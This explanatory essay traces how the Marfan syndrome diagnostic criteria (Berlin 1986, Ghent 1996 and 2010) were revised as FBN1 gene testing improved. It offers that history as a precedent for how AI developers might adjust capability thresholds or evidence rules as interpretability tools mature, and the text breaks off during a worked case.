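# Revising diagnostic criteria when a new test arrives: the Ghent criteria for Marfan syndrome as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

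## Marfan syndrome, diagnostic criteria and AI capability thresholds

Marfan syndrome is an inherited disorder of connective tissue, the material that supports the organs and holds them in place. It occurs in roughly one person in 5,000 to 10,000, according to *FBN1-Related Marfan Syndrome* in the online genetics reference GeneReviews. People with it tend to have long limbs and fingers. The lens of the eye often slips out of position, and the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, can widen until it tears. Most of these signs also occur in other disorders, and some are common in healthy people, so doctors rely on diagnostic criteria, which are written rules on which combinations of findings justify a diagnosis. International panels have agreed three sets for Marfan syndrome, the Berlin criteria (1986), the 1996 Ghent criteria and the 2010 Ghent criteria. Between 1986 and 2010, researchers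 identified the gene responsible, FBN1, and testing for it became practical, so the panels had to decide how this new kind of evidence should affect the existing criteria.

Companies that build advanced AI models may soon face a similar problem. Their safety policies describe levels of dangerous capability at which they must take stronger precautions, and they judge whether a model has reached one mainly by its behavior on tests. New tools for studying models' internal workings could add a different kind of evidence. The question is whether the procedure behind the Ghent criteria can guide developers in changing those levels, or the evidence they use to judge them, as these tools improve.

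### The disease in one family

In 1998 a 17-year-old from Birjand, in eastern Iran, saw an ophthalmologist about his poor vision. The lens of his eye had moved out of place (ectopia lentis), and he was tall with long, thin fingers, which together suggested Marfan syndrome. A cardiologist then found a bulging heart valve and a widened aortic root, the part of the aorta nearest the heart. These findings established the diagnosis. Davari and Kazemi (2014), in *Marfan Syndrome in an Iranian Family*, report that examinations of his relatives identified eleven more cases, for a total of twelve: the patient, his father, four siblings, and six children in the next generation. All twelve had displaced lenses, and four, including the original patient, needed surgery on the aorta. Genetic analysis, which followed markers in the FBN1 gene through the family, confirmed the clinical diagnosis.

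Disease in three generations in a row is typical of dominant inheritance. One altered copy of the gene is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting that copy. About a quarter of patients have no affected parent, because the change in the gene is new in them.

FBN1 encodes fibrillin-1, a protein that forms fine fibres called microfibrils in the tissue around cells. Microfibrils are part of the wall of the aorta and of the threads that suspend the lens, so a fault in one gene can affect seemingly unrelated organs. The effects vary widely, even among relatives with the same variant. GeneReviews reports a widened aortic root in more than 80 percent of adults with the syndrome and a displaced lens in about 60 percent. The Iranian family, in which every case had displaced lenses, therefore shows a clearer pattern than most doctors see.

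### Two ways to be wrong

A missed diagnosis of Marfan syndrome can be fatal. *Acute Aortic Dissection in Pregnancy in a Woman with Undiagnosed Marfan Syndrome* (Master and Day, 2012) describes a 27-year-old woman who developed sudden chest pain from a torn aorta when she was 28 weeks pregnant. Surgeons delivered her son by emergency caesarean and repaired her aorta, and both mother and son survived. Her father had died of the same kind of tear, also at 27, but her pregnancy record did not mention it. Her long arms and fingers were visible at every antenatal visit. *Late diagnosis of Marfan syndrome with fatal outcome* (Bakalli, Bekteshi and colleagues, 2009) reports a man who first learned of his condition at 34, when his aortic root was already 80 millimetres wide, and who died during surgery. Surgeons usually operate preventively when the root reaches around 50 millimetres.

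In *Long-term outcomes in heritable thoracic aortic disease*, 23 of 283 Marfan patients (8 percent) first came to medical attention with a torn aorta. Doctors can do a good deal for patients they know about, with regular scans, drugs that reduce strain on the aorta, and timely surgery, but the overall benefit is less certain. GeneReviews describes life expectancy under proper management as close to normal, while the Norwegian study *Survival, causes of death, and cardiovascular events in patients with Marfan syndrome* found mortality about five times that of the general population, among only 84 patients.

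A wrong diagnosis does slower damage. *The revised Ghent nosology for the Marfan syndrome* (Loeys, Dietz and colleagues, 2010; a nosology is a classification of diseases) lists lost careers, trouble getting insurance, needless medical bills, anxiety, and mistaken decisions about marriage and children. A child may have to give up sport unnecessarily. The wrong diagnosis can also hide a more dangerous disease. In Loeys-Dietz syndrome, which resembles Marfan syndrome, the aorta often tears at a younger age and a smaller width, so a doctor who mistakes it for Marfan syndrome may wait too long to act. The 2010 panel put accuracy ahead of speed and accepted that its rules might delay some diagnoses. The panel had to judge which error does more harm, because laboratory results could not settle that question.

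### What the gene test changed

The diagnostic criteria for Marfan syndrome included genetic evidence before they included a points score for physical signs, so the gene test did not replace the score. The 1996 Ghent criteria sorted signs into major and minor ones, and counted a known disease-causing change in FBN1 towards a diagnosis. The 2010 revision gave genetics more weight and introduced the systemic score, which gives up to 20 points for signs outside the aorta and the lens and is positive at 7 or more.

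The 2010 criteria did not make the gene test compulsory either. Loeys and colleagues explain that a formal requirement would impose costs that some countries could not easily afford, and that the test was neither perfectly sensitive nor perfectly specific. A patient with a widened aortic root and a displaced lens can be diagnosed without an FBN1 result if nothing points to a similar disease. A causal FBN1 variant, meaning a change in the gene that meets stated standards of evidence for causing the syndrome, is not enough by itself for a diagnosis.

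Some of the confusion may come from reputable sources such as GeneReviews, which requires a causal FBN1 variant to diagnose the first case in a family. It cites the 2010 criteria for this requirement, although those criteria are broader. The entry probably requires the variant because it covers "FBN1-related" Marfan syndrome, which includes the gene in its name. Marsan, Brutti and colleagues (2025) state in *A novel missense variant of FBN1 gene in a Sardinian family* that doctors can still make the diagnosis without a known FBN1 mutation. In their own case, the clinical diagnosis preceded the gene test.

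Sometimes a gene test does not settle the diagnosis. Ramirez Gandia, Cepeda Terrasa and Izquierdo (2026), in *FBN1 Variant of Uncertain Significance*, describe a 14-year-old boy with slightly displaced lenses, a systemic score of exactly 7 and an aortic root of normal width. Sequencing found a change in FBN1, but the laboratory could not tell whether it was harmful. He does not meet the 2010 criteria, but he may later because the aorta can widen with age. His doctors therefore recommend continued heart scans.

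### Measuring the aorta and counting the errors

"Normal width" needs a definition, because a tall adult has a wider aorta than a small child. The criteria use a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a measurement and the mean for people of the same age and body size:

Z = (measured width − expected width) ÷ standard deviation

*A Case Based Approach to Clinical Genetics of Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm/Dissection* describes a patient whose aorta was 5.0 centimetres wide, when the expected width was 3.53. If we assume, for illustration, a standard deviation of 0.3 centimetres for people of that size, the Z-score is 1.47 ÷ 0.3, or 4.9. The usual cut-off is 2. In the girl whom Marsan and colleagues followed, the Z-score rose from 2.99 in 2019 to 3.34 in 2020 and 3.7 in 2022. Since the Z-score already allows for growth, her aorta was widening faster than growth alone would explain.

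Measuring how often a test or a set of criteria is wrong requires a reference standard, which is an independent way of knowing who truly has the condition. Three measures depend on this standard.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.

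In *A population-based survey of FBN1 variants in Iceland*, Klemenzdottir, Arnadottir and colleagues (2023) sequenced the genomes of 27 people with a clinical diagnosis of Marfan syndrome. They also searched a database of 35,712 sequenced Icelanders for undiagnosed carriers.

| | Causal FBN1 variant found | No such variant found |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis of Marfan syndrome | 22 | 5 |
| No clinical diagnosis | 22 | about 35,700 |

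If the gene is the reference standard and the doctors' diagnosis is the test, sensitivity is 50 percent (22 out of 44) and positive predictive value is 81 percent (22 out of 27). Specificity is above 99.9 percent, mostly because the disease is rare. If the clinical diagnosis is instead the standard and the gene is the test, the same patients give a sensitivity of 81 percent and a positive predictive value of 50 percent.

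These figures are rough, and 50 percent probably overstates the share of cases that doctors catch, because the diagnosed patients came from the whole country but the search for undiagnosed carriers covered only about a tenth of it. The bigger problem is that neither standard is fully reliable. A carrier may have few signs or none, and a patient with all the signs may have a variant that sequencing missed. Loeys and colleagues list "the absence of gold standards" among the reasons the diagnosis is hard.

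Positive predictive value also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a city of 100,000 people scanned everyone's aorta and flagged each Z-score of 2 or more. At one case in 5,000, 20 people in the city would have Marfan syndrome, and the scan would flag about 16 of them. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of healthy people also exceed 2, which adds about 2,300 false positives. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged people would have the syndrome. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have it, a scan with the same error rates would flag a group in which about 97 percent have it.

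### Thresholds and evidence rules

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger safety argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). One threshold in the February 2026 version concerns AI that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

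Developers mostly look for such abilities with behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs on set tasks. An early Anthropic evaluation tested autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. These tests can miss abilities that a model has. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

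An interpretability tool reads or alters a model's internal activity to learn what the model represents or computes. A linear probe is a simple example. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes many true and false sentences, then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only those numbers. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the model's internal activity carries information about whether a sentence is true, regardless of what the model writes in its answer.

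A developer that wants to use such a tool could move the threshold, or it could keep the threshold and change the evidence rule, which is the rule for deciding whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has done both. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. In 2024 it replaced the tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it considered a stronger test, but kept the benchmark of two to eight hours of expert work. Anthropic listed the 2024 change among the cases where it may have fallen short of the letter of its policy, because one could read the policy as requiring a formal update whenever the tasks changed.

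The same distinction exists in medicine. Raising the aortic cut-off from a Z-score of 2 to 3 would move a threshold, while measuring the aorta differently could change which patients meet the cut-off without moving it. Practice varies on whether to measure while the heart is contracting or relaxing, and on whether to include the thickness of one wall. Loeys and colleagues warn that the method has to match the one used for the reference data.

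Moving a capability threshold and changing the rule for what evidence counts can both put the same AI model in a different category, so the outcome alone does not reveal which change a developer has made. A developer who moves the threshold needs to justify how much dangerous ability is tolerable before precautions start, while one who changes the evidence rule needs to show that the new evidence sorts models more accurately around the same threshold. A better interpretability tool is relevant to how accurately models are sorted, but on its own it gives no reason to tolerate more or less danger.

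The current difficulty is with the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

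## Finding where the old criteria fail

When an international panel drew up the Berlin criteria in 1986, nobody knew which gene caused Marfan syndrome, so doctors had to rely on physical signs and family history. No single sign was decisive, and according to *Perspectives on the revised Ghent criteria for the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome* (2015), that is still true. The panel wanted doctors, researchers and patients to mean the same thing by the diagnosis. Researchers also used the criteria to estimate how common the syndrome is. *Prevalence, incidence, and age at diagnosis in Marfan Syndrome* lists only five earlier studies of this, four of which relied on the Berlin criteria, so a flaw in the criteria could distort those estimates too.

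The most serious flaw turned out to be how the old criteria handled relatives. Someone with a diagnosed relative could receive the same diagnosis based on non-specific signs, which many healthy people also have. This was reasonable at the time because a patient's child is far more likely than a stranger to have the disease, so a doctor needs less further evidence to reach the same confidence. But without a gene test, nobody could check how often the lenient rule led to a wrong diagnosis.

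### The discovery of the gene

The check became possible in 1991, when Dietz, Cutting and colleagues traced the disease to the gene FBN1 in *Marfan syndrome caused by a recurrent de novo missense mutation*. The first of their two kinds of evidence was that the gene and the disease passed through families together. Geneticists express the evidence for such a link as a lod score, the base-10 logarithm of the odds in its favor. The score here was 3.9, which means the pattern was about 8,000 times more likely if the gene and the disease were linked than if families inherited them independently.

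The second was a mutation that the team found in two patients with no family history of the disease. It replaced one amino acid in the fibrillin protein with another. A harmless variant would usually have come from a healthy parent, but this one was new in the patients, as was the disease.

In *Marfan Phenotype Variability in a Family Segregating a Missense Mutation*, Dietz, Pyeritz and colleagues (1992) followed a different FBN1 mutation through one large family. They tested nine living relatives of the first patient. Those who met the Berlin criteria carried the mutation, and those without it had no signs of the syndrome, so the old criteria produced no wrong diagnoses in this family.

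The family also shows why doctors had required fewer signs to diagnose relatives. The researchers gathered records of 11 affected members over six generations, and the same mutation had affected them very differently. Three died of a torn aorta, at 27, 30 and 33. One woman, who must have carried the mutation because she passed it on, was apparently just tall with long fingers. Some adults learned only through the study that they had the syndrome. The only two people with identical signs were identical twins. A rule that required every relative to show the full syndrome would have missed several.

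The Berlin criteria performed less well in other families. Once a laboratory knew a family's mutation, it could test any relative for that exact change, whatever signs the relative had. Loeys and colleagues explain that doctors had diagnosed some relatives on family history and non-specific signs, such as a Marfan-like build or loose joints. Some of these people did not carry the mutation found in their more typically affected relatives, and so did not have the disease.

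### How a family history inflates diagnosis

In a hypothetical group of 100 children of people with Marfan syndrome, 50 have inherited the mutation. Some non-specific sign is present in 80 percent of the carriers and 20 percent of the non-carriers. A doctor who accepts any such sign as sufficient for diagnosis in a relative will diagnose 40 carriers and 10 non-carriers, so one diagnosis in five will be wrong.

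The true error rate could easily be higher, because height and build also run in families for reasons unrelated to Marfan syndrome. A tall patient's healthy children are more likely than strangers to be tall. If 40 percent of the 50 non-carriers have a non-specific sign, the doctor diagnoses 20 of them alongside the 40 carriers, and one diagnosis in three is wrong. In a tall family, the family history and the sign are only partly independent evidence.

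Referral records give some idea of how weakly the non-specific signs predict Marfan syndrome. The 2015 review describes 329 adults whom general practitioners had referred for suspected Marfan syndrome. Specialists confirmed the diagnosis in 83 percent of those referred for eye problems, 52 percent of those referred for a family history of Marfan features, 30 percent of those referred for skeletal features, and 14 percent of those referred for weak tissue and unusually flexible joints.

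Errors can also spread down the generations. Suppose a doctor wrongly diagnoses a woman because her brother has the syndrome. Her children are then recorded as having an affected parent, so the next doctor may apply the lenient rule to them too, even though their risk is no higher than anyone else's.

Sometimes the first person in a family to be diagnosed had already died. *Evaluation of the Adolescent or Adult with Some Features of Marfan Syndrome*, guidance from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, describes how doctors used to automatically attribute a death from a tear in the ascending aorta to Marfan syndrome if the post-mortem showed a certain kind of decay in the artery wall, even when the person had no other sign of the syndrome. The same decay occurs in aortic aneurysms with other causes. Families are also often vague, and may know only that a grandparent died of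 "an aneurysm", without knowing which artery was involved.

Dropping family history altogether would have been worse. Master and Day described a pregnant woman whose father's early death could have served as a warning. The panel that revised the criteria had to keep family history but ask for better evidence alongside it.

### The 1996 Ghent criteria

That panel published its revision as *Revised diagnostic criteria for the Marfan syndrome* (De Paepe, Devereux and colleagues, 1996). The panel wanted to separate Marfan syndrome more clearly from normal variation and from milder conditions that resemble it. The main changes were stricter requirements for diagnosing relatives, more weight on skeletal findings, and the inclusion of genetic evidence, which it wanted neither to ignore nor to overemphasize.

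The 1996 criteria divide the body into six organ systems and add a seventh heading for family and genetic history. A major criterion is a finding, or a set of findings, that points strongly to the syndrome, while minor criteria are weaker signs. "Involvement" is a lower standard than a major criterion, and a system can meet it with a few weaker signs. The table follows *Marfan Syndrome* (Dietz, 2001), an earlier version of the GeneReviews entry, and *Possible extracardiac predictors of aortic dissection in Marfan syndrome* (Ágg, Benke and colleagues, 2014).

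| System | Major criterion | Enough for involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | At least 4 of 8 listed signs, such as a protruding breastbone or a spinal curve of more than 20 degrees | 2 of the 8 signs, or 1 of them plus 2 weaker signs, such as loose joints |
| Eyes | Displaced lens | 2 of 3 weaker signs: a flat cornea, a long eyeball, an underdeveloped iris or ciliary muscle |
| Heart and arteries | Widened or torn ascending aorta | 1 weaker sign, such as a bulging (prolapsed) mitral valve |
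| Lungs | None | A spontaneous lung collapse, or air pockets at the top of the lung |
| Skin | None | Unexplained stretch marks, or a recurrent hernia |
| Dura (the membrane around the spinal cord) | Widening of the membrane in the lower back (dural ectasia) | The major criterion itself |
| Family and genetic history | A parent, child or sibling who independently meets the criteria, an FBN1 mutation known to cause the syndrome, or an inherited set of markers around FBN1 that follows the disease through the family | Not applicable |

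The doctor then applies one of two rules.

- For the first patient in a family, with no helpful genetic result, the diagnosis requires major criteria in two organ systems and involvement of a third.
- For someone with a known disease-causing FBN1 mutation, or with a parent, child or sibling who has the syndrome, it requires a major criterion in one organ system and involvement of a second.

The second rule is more relaxed, but both require two major criteria and the involvement of one more system. Under the second, a mutation or an affected relative counts as one of the major criteria, so a positive gene test counts about as much as a displaced lens. Having both a mutation and an affected relative counts as only one major criterion because they come under the same heading, and a carrier still needs clear physical signs for a diagnosis.

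A patient's healthy son may be tall and have loose joints, stretch marks and a bulging mitral valve. His heart and skin count as involved, and perhaps his skeleton does too. But he has no major criterion in any organ system, so the 1996 criteria do not give him the diagnosis, however many weaker signs he has. The word "independently" in the last row of the table means that a relative counts only if they would qualify on their own findings, which guards against errors spreading from parent to child.

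The stricter rule could exclude people with a proven mutation, as the identical twins in the 1992 family show. At 25, both women carried the family's mutation and met the Berlin criteria. They were tall and short-sighted, with long fingers, loose joints and bulging mitral valves, but their lenses were in place and their aortas were at the upper limit of normal. None of these findings is a major criterion in an organ system, so the twins would have lost the diagnosis under the 1996 criteria unless a fuller examination had found a major criterion, such as dural ectasia.

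The first person assessed in a family could also fail to meet the criteria. Someone with a displaced lens and a widened aorta, the two most characteristic signs of the disease, did not qualify unless a third system was involved. Loeys and colleagues later asked whether it was justified to withhold the diagnosis from such a person because they lacked a minor skeletal or skin finding.

### Why a negative gene test did not rule the disease out

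The 1996 panel did not let a negative FBN1 result rule out Marfan syndrome, because laboratories could not yet find every mutation in the gene and the panel could not be sure that FBN1 was the only gene responsible. For the same reasons, the diagnosis could stand even if the disease in a family was not inherited together with the genetic markers around FBN1.

The first reason remained valid for years. As late as 2005, Dietz estimated that laboratories could detect roughly 70 to 93 percent of mutations. One common method examined the gene's RNA copies instead of the DNA itself, so it missed mutations that made the RNA break down quickly. Part of the shortfall may also have arisen because some patients with negative results never had Marfan syndrome.

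How much a negative result should change a doctor's mind depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. If p is that earlier probability and s is the test's sensitivity, and if the test never gives a false positive, then:

Probability of disease after a negative test = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If a patient's signs are so clear that the doctor is 90 percent sure of the diagnosis, a negative result from a test with 70 percent sensitivity lowers the probability only to 73 percent. With 93 percent sensitivity, the probability is still 39 percent, which is too high to send home a patient with a widening aorta.

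Testing a relative for a mutation already known in the family is much more informative, because the laboratory is looking for one specific change. In the first invented example above, a relative with a non-specific sign had an 80 percent chance of being a carrier. If the family test catches 99 percent of carriers, a negative result cuts that chance to about 4 percent. Genetic testing could therefore reveal mistakes among relatives before it could overrule a doctor's diagnosis of a first patient.

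The worry about other genes faded more quickly. By 2005, researchers had tested 93 people with classic Marfan syndrome and found FBN1 mutations in 86. The other seven had no mutation in either of the two genes then linked to Loeys-Dietz syndrome, which were the most likely alternatives. Dietz concluded that there were no examples of Marfan syndrome caused by a different gene, but the 1996 panel did not have these data.

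### Who lost the diagnosis

Two studies applied both the Berlin and Ghent criteria to the same patients. Kousseff, Jennings and Ranells published the first in 1999, only as an abstract, and the 2015 review reports its figures. The second, *A comparison of the Berlin and Ghent nosologies* (Rose, Levy and colleagues, 2000), covered 73 patients aged one month to 62 years at the US National Institutes of Health.

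| | Kousseff and colleagues | Rose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for suspected Marfan syndrome | 104 | 73 |
| Met the Berlin criteria | 60 | 48 |
| Also met the 1996 Ghent criteria | 33 | 39 |
| Share of Berlin diagnoses kept | 55% | 81% |
| Share of Berlin diagnoses lost | 45% | 19% |

The summary of the 2015 review overstates how many patients lost their diagnosis under the 1996 criteria. It states that these criteria confirmed Marfan syndrome in only "32%–53%" of patients formerly diagnosed under the Berlin criteria. Those percentages are 33 of 104 and 39 of 73, but the denominators include everyone evaluated, even people who had never met the Berlin criteria. The correct shares are 55 and 81 percent, consistent with the losses of 45 and 19 percent given in the body of the review.

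Even so, 36 of 108 people lost their diagnosis. Each is a reclassification, a case that changes category only because the rules changed. The gap between the two clinics is too wide to be explained by chance alone, so they probably saw different kinds of patients or examined them differently. Thoroughness mattered because dural ectasia, the second most common major finding in the patients Rose and colleagues studied, is visible only on a scan. A clinic that did not scan for it would have found fewer people who met the 1996 criteria.

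The two research groups disagreed about what the lost diagnoses meant. Kousseff and colleagues worried that in patient care "under-diagnosing is replacing over-diagnosing". This was a serious concern, because someone who loses the diagnosis may also lose the regular heart scans that come with it. Rose and colleagues replied, in effect, that the 1996 criteria had rightly excluded some patients. They added that nobody could establish which set of criteria was more accurate without longer follow-up or reliable molecular tests.

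Neither study tested the reclassified patients for FBN1 mutations. Positive results would have supported Kousseff's worry, at least for those patients. Negative results would have settled less, because laboratories at the time missed many mutations. Follow-up would also have helped by showing whose aortas later widened.

Later gene testing resolved the older complaint about overdiagnosis. According to Loeys and colleagues, by 2010 laboratories could find an FBN1 mutation in up to 97 percent of patients who met the 1996 criteria, so few of those diagnoses were likely to be wrong. But that figure covers only people who met the criteria, so it excludes the 36 who lost their diagnosis.

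## Giving each finding its weight

The 1996 Ghent criteria gave every major criterion the same weight. Dural ectasia (a widened membrane around the spinal cord), which can be present without symptoms, counted as much towards the diagnosis as a widened aorta, which can kill. But as Loeys and colleagues point out, doctors understand "Marfan syndrome" above all as a warning about the aorta, and the label can harm patients who show no tangible sign of that danger. The 2010 criteria therefore weight the findings unequally, and a panel of specialists had to choose the weights.

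### The panel of 2007

The National Marfan Foundation, a patient organization in the United States, brought eleven specialists together in Brussels in February 2007 to consider changes to the criteria. Six worked in the United States, two in Belgium, two in France and one in Britain. Four of the five people who wrote the 1996 criteria took part.

By then doctors had several complaints about those criteria. Many signs appear only with age, which made children hard to diagnose. Nobody had properly validated some of the cut-offs, and some of the examinations were expensive or hard to obtain. The panel worked from its members' experience and from published groups of patients, the largest of which included about 1,000 people with FBN1 mutations. It adopted four principles: use evidence as far as possible, consider the practical effects on patients, favor signs that separate Marfan syndrome from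 other disorders, and set thresholds that serve a purpose.

The panel did not have enough evidence to settle every weight, so it filled the gaps with expert opinion. Loeys and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that there were too few data to tell whether signs outside the heart and arteries predict danger to the aorta. The *Journal of Medical Genetics* received the panel's paper in August 2009 and published it on 30 June 2010, more than three years after the panel met.

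*Perspectives on the revised Ghent criteria for the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome* argues that the panel's procedure matters more than usual because the criteria have no reference standard, an idea it links to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "legitimation by procedure". It recommends including patient organizations and experts from every country with a Marfan center, and setting open rules for choosing the experts. The 2010 paper names the panel's members and declares no competing interests, but does not explain how the foundation chose them or how they settled disagreements. A later European group, Muiño-Mosquera, Cervi and colleagues (2024), was more open about its method. *Management of aortic disease in children with FBN1-related Marfan syndrome* describes surveying the group's 14 experts repeatedly until at least 75 percent agreed on each statement, and reports the level of agreement.

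The 2007 panel announced five changes:

1. A widened or torn aortic root and a displaced lens now carry more weight than any other sign.
2. Testing of FBN1, and of the genes behind similar diseases, has a larger role.
3. Less specific signs count for less, or for nothing.
4. Patients who meet the criteria but also have findings that do not fit Marfan syndrome need further tests for other diseases.
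5. The criteria come with advice on counselling and follow-up, including for people who fall short of the diagnosis.

### The seven rules

A patient has Marfan syndrome if any one of seven rules applies. Four are for people with no family history and three are for people with an affected relative. In the table, "widened aorta" means an aortic root that is torn or has a Z-score of at least 2.

| Rule | Family history | Findings required |
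|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Widened aorta and displaced lens |
| 2 | No | Widened aorta and causal FBN1 variant |
| 3 | No | Widened aorta and systemic score of 7 or more |
| 4 | No | Displaced lens and a causal FBN1 variant already seen in someone with an aortic aneurysm |
| 5 | Yes | Displaced lens |
| 6 | Yes | Systemic score of 7 or more |
| 7 | Yes | Widened aorta, with a Z-score of at least 3 if the patient is under 20 |

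Patients without a family history can be diagnosed only if there is evidence of aortic risk. Rules 1 to 3 require the aorta to be already widened or torn. Rule 4 accepts a normal aorta, but only if the patient's variant has been found in someone else with an aortic aneurysm. Rule 1 also no longer requires a third organ system to be involved, as the 1996 criteria did.

A relative of someone with Marfan syndrome can now qualify with findings in a single organ system, which was not enough under the 1996 rules. But the findings must be strong evidence, and the family member already diagnosed must still have qualified independently. The tall, loose-jointed son who did not meet the 1996 criteria would not meet these either, because his stretch marks and bulging mitral valve give him only 2 of the 7 points he needs.

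Rules 1, 3, 6 and 7 also require the doctor to look for signs of three similar disorders (Loeys-Dietz syndrome, Shprintzen-Goldberg syndrome and the vascular form of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome) and test for them where appropriate. A split uvula or widely spaced eyes would suggest Loeys-Dietz syndrome, for example, and thin, translucent skin would suggest vascular Ehlers-Danlos. The panel expected researchers to find more genes to exclude, and they did. The Marfan Foundation's current version of the rules adds SMAD3, TGFB2 and TGFB3 to the panel's list of genes but leaves the seven rules unchanged.

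### The systemic score

The panel spread the 20 points of the systemic score over 13 findings.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Wrist sign and thumb sign | 3 (1 if only one is present) |
| Protruding breastbone (pectus carinatum) | 2 (1 for a sunken breastbone or uneven chest) |
| Heel that tilts outwards, with a lowered midfoot | 2 (1 for ordinary flat feet) |
| Spontaneous lung collapse | 2 |
| Dural ectasia | 2 |
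| Hip socket that bulges into the pelvis | 2 |
| Short trunk relative to the legs and wide arm span relative to height, without severe scoliosis | 1 |
| Sideways curve of the spine (scoliosis), or an exaggerated forward curve | 1 |
| Elbows that do not straighten beyond 170 degrees | 1 |
| Three of five facial features, such as deep-set eyes or a receding jaw | 1 |
| Stretch marks in unusual places, without pregnancy or a large change in weight | 1 |
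| Short sight of more than 3 diopters | 1 |
| Mitral valve prolapse | 1 |

The two hand signs take seconds to check. The thumb sign is present if the thumb's whole end segment sticks out beyond the far edge of the palm when the patient folds the thumb across it. The wrist sign is present if the thumb covers the entire nail of the little finger when the patient grips one wrist with the other hand.

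The panel gave more points to signs that are rare outside Marfan syndrome, even if other signs are more common within it. *A critical analysis of minor cardiovascular criteria in the diagnostic evaluation* (2006), one of the studies the panel cited, found mitral valve prolapse on echocardiograms in 66 percent of 77 patients. But Loeys and colleagues estimate that mitral valve prolapse syndrome, a separate condition, affects about 1.5 percent of the population. In a city of 100,000 people, 20 of them with Marfan syndrome, about 13 of the 20 would have a prolapsed valve, while about 1,500 people would have the other condition. Giving mitral valve prolapse one point therefore seems fair. The same reasoning separates the two deformities of the breastbone. *The Musculoskeletal Manifestations of Marfan Syndrome* (Pollock, Ridout and colleagues, 2021) reports that specialists consider a protruding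 breastbone more specific to the syndrome than a sunken one.

Some weights have less support. The hand signs together earn more points than any other item, yet Pollock and colleagues note that there are few data on how often they occur in healthy people or patients, and attribute the signs' popularity to their simplicity. The panel set separate cut-offs for the ratio of trunk to legs in white and Black adults, but had no data for Asian adults. It chose the points after judging how specific and useful each sign was. Its paper gives no calculation to show why one sign earns 3 points and another 2, or why the threshold is 7.

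The choice of 7 affects many people. The Oxford clinic where Pollock works sees around 100 people a year with suspected Marfan syndrome. Most have several skeletal signs, often scoring around 5, and only a small fraction are diagnosed with it.

### How dural ectasia lost its place

Dural ectasia lost more diagnostic weight than any other sign, going from a major criterion in 1996 to 2 points out of 20 in 2010, although it is very common in Marfan syndrome. Pollock and colleagues cite studies that found it in 63 to 97 percent of patients.

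The trouble is that it also occurs in the diseases that doctors most need to tell apart from Marfan syndrome. Loeys and colleagues describe it as common in Loeys-Dietz syndrome, and it has also turned up in patients with confirmed vascular Ehlers-Danlos syndrome. How far a sign should shift a doctor's opinion depends on the ratio between its frequency in one disease and its frequency in the other:

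Odds after the finding = odds before × (frequency in Marfan syndrome ÷ frequency in the alternative)

Suppose a doctor considers Marfan syndrome and Loeys-Dietz syndrome equally likely, and dural ectasia occurs in 80 percent of Marfan patients and 60 percent of Loeys-Dietz patients. (The Loeys-Dietz figure is invented for illustration.) Finding dural ectasia raises the probability of Marfan syndrome from 50 percent to only 57 percent. A displaced lens is less common than dural ectasia in Marfan patients, occurring in about 60 percent. But if only 1 percent of Loeys-Dietz patients had one, finding it would raise the probability of Marfan syndrome from 50 percent to 98 percent.

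There were also practical objections to using dural ectasia as a major criterion. Researchers hadn't agreed on whether CT or MRI was the better scan for it, or on what width should count as abnormal, so a diagnosis could depend on a measurement that different hospitals made differently. In *Critical appraisal of the revised Ghent criteria for diagnosis of Marfan syndrome*, Radonic, de Witte and colleagues (2011) applied the new rules to 180 adults who already had the diagnosis, and three of them lost it because dural ectasia now counted for less.

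The panel removed other signs altogether. It dropped loose joints, a high-arched palate and recurrent hernias because they were too common in people without the syndrome. It replaced a long eyeball and a flat cornea with short sight, partly because ophthalmologists routinely measure short sight but not the other two. It dropped widening of the main pulmonary artery, which is frequent in Marfan syndrome, because the sign is not specific and the panel wanted more research on where to set a cut-off. It also dropped aneurysms further down the aorta, which are rare in Marfan syndrome without a widened root and have many other causes. Doctors still have to watch for these aneurysms because they can be dangerous, and a finding can matter for treatment even if it is of little use in identifying the disease.

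### More weight for the gene test

The 2010 criteria give genetic findings more weight than the 1996 criteria did. A patient with a causal FBN1 variant, a widened aorta and no other signs can now be diagnosed under rule 2, whereas the 1996 criteria also required involvement of a second organ system.

The test nevertheless stayed optional because it was expensive and could miss cases. The 2015 review puts conventional sequencing of FBN1 in Germany at more than €4,000, compared with €389 a year for outpatient assessment under the 1996 criteria, and concludes that savings on examinations could not make up the difference. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* (2025) reports causal variants in about 91 to 93 percent of patients who meet the Ghent criteria. If the panel had required a variant for diagnosis, seven to nine of every hundred such patients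 would have lost theirs.

Rule 3 therefore applies even to patients whose FBN1 test is negative. A positive result can complete the diagnosis, while a negative one gives the doctor more reason to test for other diagnoses without ruling out Marfan syndrome.

No rule allows a doctor to diagnose Marfan syndrome from an FBN1 variant alone, without examining the patient, partly because variants in this gene are linked to a range of conditions. Some people with a variant have displaced lenses but a normal aorta throughout life. Others have Weill-Marchesani syndrome, which makes people short, with short fingers and stiff joints, almost the reverse of the typical Marfan build.

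### An adult one point short

A hypothetical 30-year-old has no family history of Marfan syndrome, no displaced eye lenses, and an aortic Z-score of 2.4. The systemic score is 6, with 3 points for having both the wrist and thumb signs, 2 for a protruding breastbone, and 1 for unexplained stretch marks across the lower back.

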